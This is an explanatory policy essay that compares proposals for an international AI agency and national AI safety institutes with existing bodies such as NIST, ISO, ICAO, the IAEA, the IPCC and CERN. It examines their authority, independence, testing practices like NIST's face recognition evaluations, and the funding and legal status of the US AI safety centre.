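# An international AI agency compared with existing technical standards and safety bodies

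## What is being compared, and what can a comparison show?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. An international AI agency would be a larger organisation of many countries that might pool research, set common safety rules, or check that states and companies follow them. Such an agency has only been proposed, and the several dozen proposals differ a good deal.

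People who propose a new AI body tend to explain it by comparing it to an existing one, and five come up often. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, develops methods of measurement and publishes technical guidance, including a framework for managing AI risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes technical standards that are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety standards for international flight and audits governments against them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites for signs that a state is diverting material to weapons. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate research and summarises it for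 governments.

An "IPCC for AI" would write reports, while an "IAEA for AI", which Sam Altman of OpenAI called for in 2023, would presumably send inspectors. Choosing a name therefore settles a lot about the body's authority, meaning what it can get others to do and the law, market or treaty that makes them do it. The name also reflects assumptions about the body's independence, meaning its freedom to choose, carry out and publish its work without permission from its funders or those it judges.

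### The institutes and the agency

The safety institutes already exist, so they are easier to describe than the proposed agency. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the policy think tank IAPS, groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together. All three are technical government bodies that work on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. They mainly run evaluations, which test what a particular model can do or how it behaves in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological misuse. They also do research, write guidelines for industry, and act as go-betweens for governments and companies. Unlike these three, the EU's equivalent sets standards that feed into a wider regulatory process.

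The names of these bodies keep changing. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI and then CAISSI, but it has remained the same testing centre in the Commerce Department.

The case for an international agency starts with problems beyond a national institute's reach. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that people can use or misuse an AI product across borders, so a country with careful rules is still exposed to the risks its neighbours' rules allow. Governments also have a reason to regulate their own developers lightly, because the geopolitical gains from AI are large. Conflicting national rules could keep useful systems out of countries that want them.

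Many who accept all this propose combining features of several existing bodies. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which argues for a framework centred on the United Nations, takes inspection combined with technical assistance from the IAEA, regular scientific assessment from the IPCC, binding dispute settlement from the World Trade Organization, and legally binding rules on reporting epidemics from the World Health Organization. Each of these features developed in a different legal setting, and it is far from obvious that they would work together.

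### A scale of authority

The precedents are easier to compare when their powers are ranked from mildest to strongest. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which appears below alongside ICAO, is an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering.

| Power | A body that has it | Why others go along |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | IPCC | They find the evidence convincing, or useful |
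| Measuring | NIST, AI safety institutes | Companies volunteer their products, or want the result |
| Writing voluntary standards | ISO | Customers and trading partners expect it |
| Having standards adopted in law or contracts | ISO and ICAO, through governments and buyers | A national regulator or a court can act on a breach |
| Auditing states | ICAO, FATF | Other states may restrict access to their markets |
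| Inspecting sites | IAEA | A treaty obliges them |
| Approving or forbidding products | National regulators, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration | Selling or operating without approval is illegal |

A single organisation can sit at several points on this scale. Trevor Findlay's chapter on the IAEA in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies by outside experts, shows that the agency's mandatory inspections belong to its safeguards, the system for detecting diversion of nuclear material. For reactor safety and the protection of nuclear material from terrorists, the agency only recommends standards, sends advisory missions and relies on voluntary reports. So anyone who proposes an IAEA for AI safety has to say whether they mean the safeguards or the weaker system that deals with accidents.

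The scale also leaves out who punishes violations, which is often not the body that sets the standards. ICAO publishes audits of its member states but cannot enforce its standards. Individual governments enforce them by barring another country's airlines. An AI auditor with the same formal powers would have much less authority than ICAO if no governments were willing to close their markets.

Ho and colleagues similarly rank forms of monitoring by how intrusive they are. Self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, is the least intrusive. Audits of national regulation are more intrusive, and detecting and inspecting large data centres would be the most. Ho and colleagues note that states may be less willing to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

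### Four kinds of independence

"Independent" is a word that institutions apply to themselves rather freely, and it helps to ask each time: independent of whom?

A national institute needs independence from its host government. Ministers can typically choose its head, set its budget and rewrite its mission. The American institute has had three names in a few years, which suggests how easily a government can redirect such a body.

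Independence from the companies is a separate matter. IAPS reports a criticism that the institutes' close and productive relationship with industry might affect their impartiality. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, similarly argues that once a researcher discloses ties to industry, regulators and the public may doubt the findings, whatever their quality. His favourite example of good risk research comes from business, though. Insurers realised that drivers in safer cars would make fewer claims, so they developed crash tests through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, where fewer than ten engineers and scientists design and run the tests on new models. The insurers' money did little harm because insurers profit when cars get safer, but money from carmakers would be more of a problem.

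International bodies face a version of this problem in staying independent of their member states. Findlay says the IAEA's staff can act only with the approval and support of its members, especially the powerful ones. The staff still have some freedom to act, because few governments can follow everything the agency does. The founders of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tried to write this kind of independence into its convention, which forbids the director-general to seek or receive instructions from any government.

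Bodies can also be compared by how independent they are in funding and information. The United States pays up to a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, which gives it influence over the agency whatever the statute says. Access to information may matter even more for AI. A body that can see a model only when the developer allows it cannot fully choose what to study, however secure its funding. Ho and colleagues expect any international research project to have trouble getting access, because companies know that researchers with deep access to a model might copy it or learn how to rebuild it.

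A body can have some of these four without the others. A government could fund an institute generously and not interfere in its work, but the institute might still depend on companies for every model it tests. An agency could have a guaranteed income and still need its members to vote before it can name an offender.

### Two maps of the proposals

Ho and colleagues started with four objectives (spreading the benefits of AI, harmonising regulation, making development and use safe, and managing geopolitical risk), listed eight functions that might serve them, and grouped those functions into four possible bodies. Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, which is relevant because the paper is about overseeing such companies.

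"International Institutions for Advanced AI" proposes a Commission on Frontier AI, modeled on the IPCC, that would build scientific agreement about risks and opportunities. This would be difficult because there was much less research on the risks of advanced AI when the paper was written than the IPCC has to work with. The IPCC assessment it cites had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Without an established science, politics could also influence the commission more easily.

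An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries implement them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents are ICAO, the IAEA and FATF. The organisation would struggle to decide what it covers, because AI changes faster than standards committees work, and a frontier model may be both outdated and widespread a year later. It would also have to give states a reason to join. Ho and colleagues suggest offering access to AI technology or computing power, or restricting imports of AI from countries without certification.

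The Frontier AI Collaborative would get advanced AI to countries that cannot build it, much as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines, but it could spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones. Finally, an AI Safety Project, modeled on large scientific collaborations such as CERN, would gather researchers and computing power for technical safety work. It might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models.

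The most useful part of the paper may be its grid showing which functions serve which objectives. Setting standards gets a "yes" for harmonising regulation and for safe development, but a "no" for managing geopolitical risk. Only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, such as chips, get a "yes" for managing that risk. If that is right, even a very good ISO or IPCC for AI would do little about a race between great powers.

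The second map is the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review by Maas and Villalobos. It sorts 49 proposals into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating policy and regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, stabilising and responding to emergencies, conducting joint research, and distributing benefits. It also lists 35 commonly cited precedents and 24 that the AI literature had mostly overlooked. The overlooked precedents include ISO, listed as a body that writes non-binding ("soft-law") guidelines.

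The IAEA is listed under four of the seven models, as a regulator, as an enforcer through its safeguards department, for its 1986 convention on early warning of nuclear accidents, and for its bank of nuclear fuel for countries that need it. So two people can both ask for an IAEA for AI and want institutions that hardly overlap.

Creating a new organisation is only one option. The Institute for Law & AI review also considers relying on the foreign effects of national laws, applying existing international law, adapting existing organisations, and inventing something without precedent. It warns that proposals modelled on organisations from decades ago may underestimate how much has changed since. States now tend to extend old norms or adapt old institutions, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties. Microsoft's collection gives a similar caution about ICAO,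 which dates from the end of the Second World War, when formal treaty commitments were easier to secure.

Microsoft concludes that we should ask less which institution to copy and more which functions AI needs. That seems mostly right, though Microsoft has a stake in the answer. But a function copied from an institution can fail without the circumstances that made it work there. An AI agency could adopt aviation's audits, for example, and still lack a threat like losing access to the American air travel market, which helps make those audits effective.

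### What an analogy can prove

Most of the serious work on analogies in AI governance concerns nuclear weapons and nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their reference lists. Hatz included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly used the nuclear case, but excluded those that engaged too little with nuclear history or theory, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons.

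The works fall into four problem areas. Some cover the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed post-war plans for international control. Others concern strategy between rival powers. A large group covers international institutions and agreements, and the IAEA is the body these works most often use as a model and most often criticise. The newest group covers domestic safety regulation, such as the licensing of power stations, and is the most optimistic of the four.

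Critics of the nuclear analogy usually point out that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, that it has uses in every part of the economy, and that governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that much of the literature never needed close similarity. Authors also use the nuclear case for three other purposes, which require only a rough likeness.

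One use of a comparison is to borrow concepts. Deterrence theory gives people words for a stand-off between AI powers, and the words help even where the stand-off works differently. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) bases a proposal on this kind of borrowing. Over roughly fifteen years, RAND, the American research organisation, and researchers around it developed concepts such as crisis stability and second-strike capability. *AI Governance* proposes a small institute, with about fourteen scholars and $12 million a year, to develop such concepts for AI. The proposal expressly does not assume that AI resembles nuclear weapons.

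Comparisons can also provide warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to one of the studies in Hatz's review, because of the perception that it would cement American dominance. An AI proposal that freezes one country's lead would probably be rejected for the same reason. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study of the Manhattan Project is also in Hatz's review, cites Soviet spying on the bomb programme to warn against postponing safety work on the assumption that secrecy will keep rivals far behind.

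Third, a comparison can widen the range of options considered. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, and an official American report then worked out a version of it in detail. This precedent makes it harder to dismiss an equally drastic idea for AI as something no serious government would discuss, but it doesn't show that the idea would succeed.

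Hatz's central finding should stand, with one reservation. The review covers only works whose authors had already decided that nuclear history held lessons for AI and had recommendations to make, so it is good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but it can't show how often the resulting advice is sound.

Hatz reports harder objections from the literature. History offers no counterfactual, so nobody can observe how many states would have nuclear weapons today if the IAEA had not been founded in 1957. There was only one nuclear age, so researchers cannot compare cases to tell which of its many features mattered. The historical record may also be biased. The list of popular precedents has a separate bias, because it leans heavily towards organisations that survived. The Institute for Law & AI review mentions failed early twentieth-century schemes for international control of military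 aviation, but few people advocate a similar scheme for AI.

### The form of the argument

Proposals that go beyond concepts and warnings, and say that a certain body should exist because an older one worked, share a structure:

Body B achieved result X because of conditions C. AI meets conditions C, so a similar body for AI would achieve X.

This argument can fail in several ways. B may not have achieved X, or may have achieved something narrower. ICAO's record in aviation safety, for instance, is much stronger than its record on aircraft emissions, where its members have agreed only on an uneasy compromise. X may have happened for reasons that aren't on the list. AI may not meet the conditions, or may meet them in one country but not another. A proposal may also describe its agency as "similar" to B and use B's famous name, but leave out the features that produced X.

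The claim about causes is the hardest to check because each organisation is a single case. Comparing different kinds of work within one organisation helps. The IAEA does its safeguards and safety work with the same headquarters and much the same members, yet it can demand inspections only for safeguards. The difference in legal obligations is therefore a better candidate for explaining that power than the agency's expertise or prestige. It also helps to compare a successful organisation with one that failed under most of the same conditions, which is more useful than another account of the success.

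If AI does not meet the conditions under which an existing body succeeded, that body's success does not support the case for an international AI agency. The agency might still work for other reasons, but its supporters would have to argue for it directly.

### Trying it on "a CERN for AI"

CERN is a fair test because hardly anyone disputes that it succeeded. In the late 1940s no single European country could afford accelerators like those the Americans were building, and European scientists were leaving. Twelve governments signed a convention in 1953 to build a laboratory together. CERN now runs the world's largest particle collider, and physicists discovered the Higgs boson there. The World Wide Web also began at CERN.

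Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, give six reasons for CERN's success on behalf of a confederation of European AI laboratories: a treaty, independence from industry and from any single government, a council that pairs a scientist with a political delegate from each country, large and stable funding, a single physical site, and a flow of visiting researchers who later return home. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, a former director-general of CERN who wrote about it for Microsoft's collection, attributes its success to the flexibility of the convention and the members' trust in the laboratory's management. Frazier emphasizes unusual historical circumstances and the nature of particle physics, and concludes that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work. All three accounts could be partly true, but they list different conditions for success and so lead to different verdicts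 on AI.

Comparing CERN with similar projects helps a little in identifying which of its features matter. Llewellyn Smith notes that historians partly blame the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider, an American rival, on almost continuous reviews by the US Department of Energy, whereas CERN has had one major review of its management. This supports the point about trust. However, the Institut Laue–Langevin, a neutron research centre in Grenoble, is a private company under French law that French, German and British scientific organisations own together. An international laboratory therefore does not strictly need a CERN-style treaty, though such a treaty does protect long-term funding from annual budget votes.

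The trouble gets worse at the word "similar", because the phrase "a CERN for AI" covers plans that conflict with one another:

- CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*, an idea that this European research network has promoted since 2018, means publicly owned computing infrastructure and research.
- The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes a European laboratory to build trustworthy AI systems, at €30–35 billion over three years.
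- Chatham House reports a proposal for an international research coalition with CERN's scale and collaborative spirit.
- Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, would merge the leading AI efforts into one secure and transparent project, and is openly unsure that this is the right overall plan.
- The Future of Life Institute (2024) published a version in which one facility would carry out all frontier training runs, under the eye of a separate agency for verification.

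The European Commission also uses the CERN label, for a set of supercomputing centres and research grants. Hoos and Irgens object that nothing in those plans resembles the CERN model. Their organisation has its own proposal to defend, but if their six conditions really explain CERN's success, that success is not evidence that a plan lacking those conditions would work.

CERN is a decent precedent for a public AI research laboratory. It shows that governments can pool money for decades to build what none could afford alone, and keep good scientists by doing so. AI is similar in that computing power is expensive and attracts researchers. But Llewellyn Smith doubts that an AI organisation would need infrastructure that takes decades to build, or that it would serve thousands of visiting users as CERN does. CERN also never had to compete for staff with companies selling the product of its research.

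CERN is the wrong precedent for a single project that controls all frontier AI development. Its founders wanted European physicists to be able to compete with American ones, so it was never a monopoly. The authority proposed in the Baruch Plan is a closer model, but it was never created. CERN is also a poor fit because its convention requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work, while a facility that trains the most dangerous models would have to keep its most important results secret.

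## Is a national AI safety institute like NIST?

The American AI safety institute is part of NIST, so in the United States the comparison is partly literal. Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, a measurement laboratory. Its traditional job is to maintain the country's reference measurements and help other laboratories check their instruments. For example, it sells peanut butter whose composition its chemists have measured very precisely, so that a food laboratory can check its equipment by analysing a jar. NIST also writes guidance on subjects such as computer security. It doesn't license products, inspect companies or fine anyone.

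NIST still has a lot of influence because people with more power than it has keep adopting what it writes. Those who want an AI safety institute to resemble NIST mostly hope for another technical body that can change what companies do without taking part in enforcement.

### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

A president can order federal agencies to follow a NIST document, legislatures can refer to it in statutes, and government buyers can write it into contracts. For example, the Defense Department writes SP 800-171, a NIST publication on protecting sensitive information, into its contracts. PolicyRisk, a reference site, lists SP 800-171 under the department's certification scheme for contractors.

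A guidance document can matter in court even if no law mentions it. A negligence case depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and American courts generally accept a recognised standard as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what reasonable care involves. Insurers can also ask about the practices the guidance recommends before they set a premium. A company can still ignore the guidance, but it may have to explain that choice if something goes wrong.

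The Cybersecurity Framework shows how the first route works. It is a guide that sorts an organisation's security work into functions such as identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks, responding and recovering. It went from an idea to a federal requirement in a little over four years:

- In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to develop a voluntary framework with industry and others, based on standards and practices that already existed.
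- In February 2014 NIST released it as a structure that organisations, regulators and customers could use to build or assess a security programme.
- Later that year Congress passed the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which reinforced NIST's role, as NIST's *Background* page on the framework explains. Use of the framework was still voluntary.
- In May 2017 President Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 13800* (2017), under which each agency head "shall use" the framework "or any successor document".

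The order gave agency heads 90 days to report which security risks they had chosen to accept and how they would put the framework into practice. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the president's budget office then judged whether those choices were good enough for the executive branch as a whole. The budget director had a further 60 days to send the president that assessment and a plan to fix any gaps. An older law already made agency heads responsible for their own agencies' security, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the order went further.

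Because the order also covered successor documents, NIST could revise the framework and the revision would apply to every agency without a new order. NIST gained no enforcement power, however. The obligation rested on the president's authority over agency heads, and other offices checked compliance.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework remained voluntary for private companies. NIST later reported that it had been downloaded more than half a million times and translated into Hebrew, Italian, Japanese and Spanish. This is good evidence of interest, but it doesn't show that anyone's network became more secure.

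### The AI framework has not got as far

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after a long public process, as it had with the cybersecurity guide. The work took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the framework as intended for voluntary use, and what legal force it has comes mainly from US states.

Colorado tried to go furthest, with a 2024 AI act that would have required organisations deploying certain AI systems to run a risk management programme in line with NIST's framework, ISO's standard for managing AI (ISO 42001), or another recognised framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* explains that following one of these also gave companies a defence if the state accused them of breaking the law. Colorado's legislature rewrote the act in May 2026, dropping the required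 programme before it applied to anyone and moving the start date to January 2027, according to *Texas TRAIGA Compliance Requirements*, a guide from Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software.

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers only the defence. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for prohibited uses of AI. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the provision that protects a defendant who substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI, a companion to the main framework, or with another recognised framework. A defendant who discovers the violation through its own testing can also escape liability. The defence writes the courts' idea of reasonable care into statute and gives companies a reason to follow NIST's guidance without requiring it.

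A state that adopts NIST's text by reference also relies on whoever can tell NIST what to write. The Texas defence, for example, refers to the most recent version of the profile, so a federal revision could change what protects a company there. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the main framework. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* page, a revised version is in progress.

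The AI framework now has roughly the status the Cybersecurity Framework had before 2017, with limited recognition in state law. It guides organisations in managing risk but doesn't set a test that a particular model could pass or fail. NIST has a better precedent for that kind of test.

### The face recognition tests

For many years NIST has tested face recognition algorithms and published how each developer's entry performed. It long called the programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test, then split and renamed it. The part that deals with identifying people is now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation.

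To have a face recognition algorithm tested, a developer sends it to NIST as an encrypted, compiled file, and NIST runs it on its own hardware. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), nobody can take part anonymously, and NIST publishes all results with the organisation's name. A developer can withdraw without public disclosure only until NIST receives the software. NIST promises to use the software only for the test and to give it to no one else without written permission. Developers may advertise their results if they add a sentence saying that NIST does not endorse them.

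The best-known product of this arrangement is a study of demographic effects, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from government records: American police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings.

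The team counted false positives, where the algorithm matches photographs of two different people, and false negatives, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person. They tested one-to-one matching, as when a phone checks its owner's face, and one-to-many searching, as when police look for a suspect in a database. They compared error rates by sex, age, and race or country of birth. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so for the other sets they used country of birth as a rough stand-in, limited to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

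False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the good-quality immigration photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. Some algorithms from China, however, had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Women had more false positives than men, and children and old people had more than the middle-aged. In searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, NIST reported more false positives for African American women, which can lead to false accusations.

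But some highly accurate one-to-many algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups, which is why publishing results by developer was so useful. A police force could have learned from an industry average that face recognition makes more mistakes with some groups, but not which supplier to choose. Grother and colleagues added more than 1,200 pages of charts with the results for each algorithm.

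The study has limits that also apply to testing AI models. Some entries were prototypes, and NIST does not test the finished commercial products that contain the algorithms. Grother and colleagues therefore advise operators to also measure a system's accuracy on their own images. The study did not investigate the cause of the differences, although Grother suggested that more diverse training data might reduce them.

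Developers keep entering, even though most will not rank near the top. The one-to-one test had attracted more than 350 algorithms by March 2026, when Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that a newcomer's best result was 112th place. Developers that do well publicize their results, as IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French biometrics company, did in an August press release about its top performance in the one-to-many test. One purpose of the tests is to help government and law enforcement agencies decide how to use face recognition, so a vendor that sells to them presumably has more to lose by not entering than by finishing 112th.

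### What the institutes do

The AI safety institutes also depend on companies to provide their products voluntarily. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. That autumn it and the British institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They examined the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and how easily users could get around its safeguards, and published a report that named the model. At that point their work fairly closely resembled the face recognition tests.

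Much of the American institute's work now concerns national security. NIST's March presentation, *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), lists the tasks the AI Action Plan gave NIST, including maintaining evaluations related to national security and examining Chinese frontier models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. In October the AI company Scale published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. It should help government agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

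UK AISI does broadly similar work to CAISI with far more money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Britain has its own measurement laboratory, the National Physical Laboratory, but the government put UK AISI in its science and technology department instead. So a country can evidently run a good testing institute outside a measurement laboratory, and the case for putting one in NIST depends on what NIST's methods and habits add.

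### Is there anything agreed to measure?

NIST can score a face recognition test against known right answers, because its records show whether two photographs are of the same person. An error rate therefore means the same thing for every developer.

Evaluations of frontier models often have no such quantity. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model would help a novice produce a dangerous virus. It could set the model a virology exam or ask experts to grade its advice. It could also give some volunteers the model and others only an internet search engine, then compare how well the two groups do at a harmless laboratory task. Researchers call the difference the model makes "uplift". These methods can easily give different results for the same model, so a company that dislikes one result can cite another, possibly with good reason.

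On 24 November 2026, as part of its effort to settle how to evaluate uplift from AI, CAISSI asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) Three years after Britain and the United States announced their institutes, the guidance on one of their central measurements is still a draft.

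But face recognition needed conventions too, and some came from NIST. An algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the pair counts as a match. Nearly all real systems use one threshold for everybody. Grother and colleagues found that most academic studies had fixed the false positive rate and then compared false negatives, which hid the largest differences, which were in false positives. They also complained that much of the public debate about biased face recognition relied on two studies of another kind of software, which guesses whether a face is male or female. NIST could correct these mistakes because it had been running face tests since the 1990s and had learned which choices matter.

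This history weakens the objection that AI has no agreed measurements, but it doesn't remove it. Even when people were confused about thresholds, somebody knew who was in the photographs. There is no comparable record of how many novices a model would turn into competent virologists, and nobody can ethically run the full experiment. Cyberattack capabilities are easier to evaluate because an evaluator can watch whether a model breaks into a test system, so NIST-style measurement will probably work there first.

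### A few companies, and results that stay private

NIST tested face recognition software from 99 developers, a majority of the industry. If one had withdrawn after a dispute, the study would have lost about one per cent of its developers. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a national AI safety institute that loses one of them in a dispute loses a large part of the field it was set up to study.

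AI companies also have less to gain from an institute's tests than face recognition vendors have from NIST's. A vendor enters in the hope of a ranking that it can advertise. An AI company wouldn't want to advertise that its model is the most capable at chemical weapons tasks. It could advertise that its model is the least helpful to terrorists, but few customers choose a model on that basis. An institute can still attract companies that want private advice rather than public scores, because it can offer expertise they can't easily hire, such as classified knowledge about weapons.

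The American institute has moved furthest from NIST's usual practice in what it publishes. ABC News reported that in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The institute still publishes some material on methods, such as the uplift draft, but a buyer who wants to compare two companies' models needs the results.

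The White House has also kept its voluntary framework for testing frontier models secret. It finalised the framework in August 2026 and had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. When NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework, by contrast, it put the comments it received on its website. A secret framework can still guide the companies that have a copy, but it can't matter in most of the ways that NIST's voluntary documents have, because a legislature can hardly refer to it in a statute and a court can't use it to decide what reasonable care looks like.

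The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the centre's director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate", according to its text of 16 June. Information that a company provides could not become public without that company's consent. It isn't clear whether that includes a test result the institute could only obtain by using the company's unreleased model. A cautious government lawyer would probably ask for consent.

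The face recognition programme deals with this by making consent a condition of entry. An AI institute could do the same, but the few powerful companies it would ask can decline. It has more freedom to evaluate models that anyone can download. In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and needed nobody's permission to do so. If nothing changes, the American public may learn more from its government about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of the American models it mostly uses.

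An institute has good reasons to keep some results private. A detailed account of how a model helped with a nerve agent would be useful to people who want to make one, while the face recognition error rates that NIST publishes don't carry that risk. But this only justifies withholding the details. An institute could still publish which model it tested, which methods it used, and whether it found a serious problem before release.

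### Slow documents and fast tests

NIST's documents take time to write because many people have a say in them. The AI framework took 18 months. The Cybersecurity Framework came out in 2014 and got its first update in April 2018. On that schedule, guidance about a particular generation of AI models would appear after most people had stopped using them.

Testing moves faster than writing formal standards. The face recognition programme runs continuously, and NIST lets a developer submit a new algorithm every four months. Speed is therefore a good objection to writing a formal standard for each new risk but a weak one to testing. An institute can issue guidance on methods that change slowly, such as how to choose a comparison group or report uncertainty, and change the test questions whenever it needs to.

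Testing an AI model before release is harder than testing face recognition software. NIST takes face recognition entries first come, first served, and developers can wait their turn. An AI company with a launch date may give an institute only a short time to test a model, then change the model or its safeguards before release. A continuous programme would help by letting testers return to the released version, but the public might already be using a model with a serious flaw by the time testers reported the flaw.

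### "Measurement is the job"

Supporters of the NIST comparison can reasonably answer much of this by arguing that AI lacks agreed measurements because the science is young, and that measurement laboratories exist to develop them. On this view, it would make little sense for NIST to stay out of AI until someone else had worked out how to measure it.

In July 2026, NIST launched a programme to test AI models, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) (NIST, 2026). Organisations contribute private datasets, each with a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs every model on the same data and scores it in the same way. It publishes a leaderboard that names each model and reports the uncertainty in its score. Keeping the data private addresses a weakness of published tests. Models learn from enormous amounts of public text, so a published test may end up in the training data,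 and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers.

AITE started small, with three tests and results from one model. The tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos, which are useful to measure but are little help in judging whether a model is dangerous. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks and datasets in four phases, whose timing depends on its capacity and on how many people take part. NIST's *FAQs* also warn that a model's score on these tasks may not carry over to new ones. That is a serious limit for safety work, because the worrying cases are often ones nobody thought to test.

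AITE is good evidence that the face recognition programme's methods can be applied to AI models in general, but weak evidence that they will work for dangerous capabilities, because NIST hasn't yet tested any through AITE. The uplift draft is more directly relevant to dangerous capabilities and a better place to look for progress.

Better measurement would also leave someone else to decide what to do about the results. NIST reports a face recognition algorithm's false positive rate, and an airport or police force decides whether that rate is acceptable. If CAISSI finds that a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the company decides whether to release it. Under the arrangements described here, no government official has to approve that decision. This division of labour works well for face recognition, but it could mean that an AI institute produces accurate results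 and nobody is obliged to act on them. Some proposals would have licensed private verifiers or a regulator make such judgments, but NIST's model includes neither.

### The law and the money

The executive branch set up the American institute without a statute of its own. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a 2024 bill whose sponsors included Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would have given it one, but Congress did not pass the bill before the term ended.

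In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte. The bill would establish the centre within NIST and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre would evaluate frontier systems for cyberattack, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats under voluntary agreements with companies, and could also study foreign models. Its director would have 180 days to define which systems the law covers. Legally, the centre would be very similar to the rest of NIST, because the bill gives the director no power to regulate, make rules or enforce them.

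The centre would be weaker than NIST in one respect. NIST's publications matter because other authorities are free to use them, but under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, no federal, state, local or tribal government could use information that a company shares with the centre to regulate the company's related activities. A state could still adopt the centre's guidelines, as Texas has done with NIST's generative AI profile. But if the centre learned from a company's files that its model was dangerous, a state regulator couldn't act on those files. The clause is clearly meant to encourage sharing, since companies would share much less if every document might lead to a penalty, but it would also make the centre's most important discoveries the hardest to act on.

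The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. For fiscal 2026 it appropriated up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure and promised to work on it.

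Staffing raises the same difficulty. The bill would let the Commerce Department hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules on federal appointments and pay them as much as the vice president. Obernolte proposed removing that cap, but withdrew this amendment too. Fifteen experts could do useful work on a few models, but they would struggle to develop testing methods while also testing every major release for cyberattack risks and several kinds of weapons risks.

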